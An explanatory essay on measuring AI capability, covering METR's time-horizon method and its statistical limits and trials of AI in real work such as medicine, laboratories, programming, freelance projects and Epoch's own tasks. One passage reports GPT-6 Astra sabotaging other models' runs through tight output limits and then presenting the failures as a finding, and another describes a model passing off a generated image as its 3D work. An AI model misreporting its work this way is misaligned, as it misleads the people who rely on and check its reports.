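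Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

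The shortage of tasks affected earlier results too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. If a system always solves half of those tasks and always fails the others, its success rate on them has a margin of error of 26 percentage points. The fitted curve reduces this uncertainty by using results on shorter and longer tasks, but only if its shape is right.

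The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR expanded its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

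### Tasks longer than those tested

The fitted curve gives a chance of success for tasks of any length, including untested lengths. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's length. The horizon is then a half-life, so a system with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and so on.

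| Task length | METR's curve (slope 0.7) | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.002% |

The two curves are nearly the same below the horizon but differ greatly far above it. A constant chance of failure would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth, which fits the flatter curve better. The curve is probably flatter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so some very long tasks are still easy for the system. But a future set of long tasks could have a different mix of easy and hard ones.

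Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curve already fits badly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. When they fitted a more flexible curve relating task length to difficulty, it was nearly flat over that range, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The way METR timed people may be part of the reason. In a small sample of recordings, Kwa and colleagues saw that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

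Outside that range the relation was close to a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same for tasks longer than the present ones. Difficulty could level off again, for instance if very long projects are mostly routine work, or it could rise steeply.

Forecasts of future systems also extend the trend over time, so they depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was mid-2029. A 167-hour horizon is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Counting from November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a one-month horizon around September 2027, and a doubling time of seven months would give one in mid-2028. If the estimate of today's horizon were off by a factor of two, either date would move by only one doubling time.

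Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to the original forecast, but it was measured on different, harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't really comparable.

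### Other fields

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That inference generalises from software to all other office work. METR rejects it, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. In early results, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics contests and science questions. The software horizon was about an hour and a half, so the horizon for computer use was roughly one minute. These figures are from mid-2025, and the gap may have changed a lot since, but at the time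 a software horizon could have badly misled someone who wanted an AI to fill in web forms.

Even within software, the trend depends on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. They suspect that SWE-bench's annotators underestimated how long the easy tasks take, which would make older models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

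In some fields a horizon has little meaning, because the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a system succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found this with questions about videos, and that a later study found it across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Suppose a system solves 60% of one-minute tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by only 0.1 with each doubling of task length. Its horizon is 17 minutes. If it solved 65% instead, the horizon would more than quadruple, to 73 minutes. If the log-odds fell by 0.7 per doubling, the same change would move the horizon only from 1.5 minutes to 1.8. Anyone quoting a horizon for a new field should first check that success there really falls with length.

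### Tasks that are poorly specified or hard to score

A program marks every task in METR's original set. Few penalise a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. To see how much such differences from real work matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes by itself or the system has to conserve a limited resource. Among tasks of equal length, systems did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness made horizons shorter without slowing their growth.

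That is encouraging, but a program could score even the messiest of these tasks. When METR later judged the overall quality of systems' work instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

Progress may also be faster on tasks that a program can mark, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster recent progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

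METR's November 2026 report includes some of that harder work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at this work too, but a few grades from expert judges are too little data to estimate a doubling time.

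Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index rather than measuring them directly. The two sides may also base task length on people who work at different speeds. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of staff who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap with OpenAI's horizons. Messier tasks and stricter marking could plausibly explain the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 7.

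### Whether one property is enough

The time a task takes a person leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives the example of simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly but AI systems may fail. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time but an AI very little. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success on their tasks, but those tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Over such a wide range, almost any sensible measure of task size would predict success to some extent. A company can't use length to choose which of its two-hour jobs to hand over to an AI, because the curve gives the same success rate for all of them.

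The main argument for using length is practical. Anyone can time a task before running any AI on it, and most people understand an hour of work more easily than 150 points on an index. The horizon has also tracked progress from systems that could barely pick out a file to systems that complete projects lasting days. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's general ability on METR's tasks and rescaled it, and the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The rise in horizons therefore reflects real improvement on these tasks, even if the values in hours are somewhat off.

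But the labels matter to people who want to know how much better systems have become. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can usually show that one system is better than another, but not how many times better. Measuring in hours doesn't solve this, because a doubled horizon means the tasks are twice as long, not that the system is twice as able. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that a longer horizon can require very little extra ability. For someone with a particular job in mind, the system's success rate on similar jobs of that length is more useful, and a few dozen timed tasks from their own work would be enough for a first estimate.

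## Trials and observations of AI in real work

Testing an AI system on a few dozen of an office's own sums shows how often the system gets them right, but not whether the clerks will finish the accounts sooner. That also depends on how they enter the sums, whether they notice wrong totals and how long they spend checking.

AI systems often do worse in real work than their benchmark scores suggest, for three possible reasons. The problems may be different, people may judge success by a stricter standard than the benchmark's marking rule, or users may get less out of the system than testers would. Most studies of real work differ from benchmarks in all three ways, but a few come close to differing in only one.

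### Medical advice from a chatbot

In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide by chance who uses the AI, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it. They named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

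When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

This trial isolates the effect of involving a person, since the medical problems and the models were the same with and without one. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations. About half of the loss in accuracy therefore came from conversations where it mentioned none, presumably because people left out symptoms that were in the full description. The other half came from people not picking the right suggestion out of the reply.

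Chatbots can also give poor answers when no user is involved. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, and between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers as unsafe. The doctors checked for potential harm as well as errors, so a high score on a medical exam wouldn't rule out results like these.

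Systems built for conversation may lose less accuracy between benchmarks and real use. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study of AMIE, a system for diagnostic dialogue, with 159 scenarios and 20 primary care doctors. AMIE did well on diagnosis and conversation, and could ask useful follow-up questions. But it exchanged text messages with trained actors, who may describe symptoms more fully than a worried patient would.

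### Novices in a biology laboratory

Adding a person doesn't always lower a model's performance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology benchmarks with either language models or only the internet. Their accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On many of the tests, novices with a model did about as well as the models alone, or better.

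*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks, such as growing cells, in a real laboratory. One group had access to language models and the other had only the internet. Both groups had little experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

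Only about nine people completed the core set, so the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit on that measure. The individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference of 13.5 points with a margin of error of about 15 points. The models may have helped somewhat, but the trial showed no sign of the threefold improvement that novices showed at a computer.

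Both studies gave language models to novices, so the presence of a person can't explain why their results differ. The most likely reason is that the problems were different, because a correct written answer doesn't give a novice the manual skill to use a pipette. A single trial of both kinds of task would provide stronger evidence than this comparison, since the two studies recruited different people and may have used different models.

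### Experienced programmers

According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the best models of early 2025 could by themselves resolve 40% to 52% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. This might suggest that programmers with access to such models would save a lot of time.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how AI tools affected the time 16 developers took to complete 246 tasks. The tasks came from mature projects on which the developers had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, which were mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time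 by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

A model that solves half of a benchmark's issues can still slow people down. Suppose a fix takes an hour by hand, and trying the AI first takes 15 minutes of writing instructions, waiting and checking. If the AI's fix is good enough half the time, the average time per fix falls to 45 minutes. If it is good enough only one time in five, the average rises to 63 minutes.

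The trial measured the effect of allowing AI but can't separate the causes of that effect. The developers' tasks came from large projects they knew well, unlike many benchmark problems. Their standards were probably stricter than a set of automatic tests. The developers also did much of the work themselves. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

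METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that AI had reduced task times by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though neither result was statistically significant. The true benefit may have been larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit tasks they would have wanted it for. The slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools, which are much better than those in either study.

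### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as solved if the model's code passes a set of automatic tests. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. To measure how much this matters, METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five models from 2024 and 2025, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests.

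The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches for only about 21%. Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know which patches people had written, accepted only 68% of these. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 24, with a margin of error of about 5.

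This study isolates the effect of the success criterion better than any other here, because both tests and maintainers judged the same patches. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers found more quality problems in GPT-5's code.

The models may still be able to write acceptable code despite this result. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

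Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. SWE-bench Verified had already been checked for unfair tests, so the share may be higher on other benchmarks.

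### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's instructions, any input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

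The best agent managed this on six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, reported that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't of professional quality and that 35.7% included incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that stopped early.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A prediction, based on the first result, that AI was years away from doing such work would have proved badly wrong within 13 months.

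Some of the early rise may have come from changes to the setup the models worked in. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents operate more than 30 professional applications on a full desktop, with up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the project's budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

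The index uses both different problems and a different success criterion from most benchmarks, so a low score doesn't show which of them is responsible. But the organisers did test how much the marking matters. They built an automated judge and adjusted it so that its average for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
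|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the AI models almost as people did but greatly overestimated how often a client would accept the newer models' work. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture of the room, which came from an image generator, not from the 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. A benchmark with automated marking could exaggerate progress in the same way if newer systems become better at producing work that looks right at a glance.

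The projects also test METR's use of task length to predict success. Success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Agents still failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

### One organisation's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the design. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received its own Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without help.

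Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements for human work. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

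The share of requirements a system meets can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes without needing correction. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements will meet all ten only 35% of the time. Artificial Analysis found a far larger difference in June 2026 on its own set of 91 office tasks. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

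Epoch repeated its test on newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two were roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Luck could account for part of the difference. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison on 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The result also depends on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. A research organisation and a law firm could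 therefore have good reason to prefer different models.

In other cases, the index correctly indicated how models would compare. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on it. Both also scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's results, although freelance design projects have little in common with most of the benchmarks behind the composite index. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the composite index, just below GPT-6 Astra, and the two tied on Epoch's own tasks. A composite index can therefore be a reasonable first guide to how models will compare at work, but it can miss differences large enough to change which one a user should choose.

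### The same task more than once

A user who relies on an AI agent every day also needs to know whether it will do a task as well tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University studied this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The published version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as handling refunds and flight changes.

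Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail. One of their measures is *outcome consistency*, the average over all tasks of:

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0.36 if the agent solves it four times out of five, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

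Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models had low consistency, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The researchers combined consistency, robustness to such changes and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence into an overall reliability score. Over two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

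Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers measured consistency. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would welcome the change. We should therefore expect slow progress on consistency while agents are starting to solve tasks they used to fail. This problem doesn't affect the finding about reworded instructions, which is based on an agent's accuracy before and after the rewording.

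This study involved no users and doesn't measure performance in a real workplace. It shows how much the success criterion matters, because the same attempts can score well on average accuracy but poorly on consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but too low for one that works alone. The gap between the accuracy each needs grows when tasks depend on one another, because a person who checks each step could catch an error before it affects later tasks.

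Errors in a benchmark can make an agent seem less reliable than it is. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, agents appeared more overconfident, because they were sometimes sure of a correct answer that the benchmark marked as wrong.

### How testers choose the work

None of these studies randomly sampled the work people might give to AI, so their success rates are not estimates for work in general. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three benchmarks based on professional work. The Remote Labor Index mainly contains projects with visual results, which may be harder for models than text. APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law that were chosen because models find them difficult. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but each task includes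 everything the model needs, so the model never has to search through disorganised files. Models had come closest to a perfect score on GDPval.

The choice of tasks can also favour the models. To test AI agents, the freelance marketplace Upwork used simple, clearly defined jobs on which agents had a reasonable chance of success. It left out open-ended and complex jobs, which it says make up the vast majority of work on its site. The same model could score high on this test and low on APEX-Agents, and both scores could be accurate.

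In a survey for Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, one worker in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of workers. The survey doesn't show how good the results were, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. But the survey is evidence that people have already found plenty of work that AI can do, which a test made up of difficult tasks would miss.

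Epoch's own test shows how such work can disappear from the results. The test originally included making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated the step in its daily work. If they had kept it as a twelfth task of equal weight and it had received a perfect score, an average of 65% would have been 68%.
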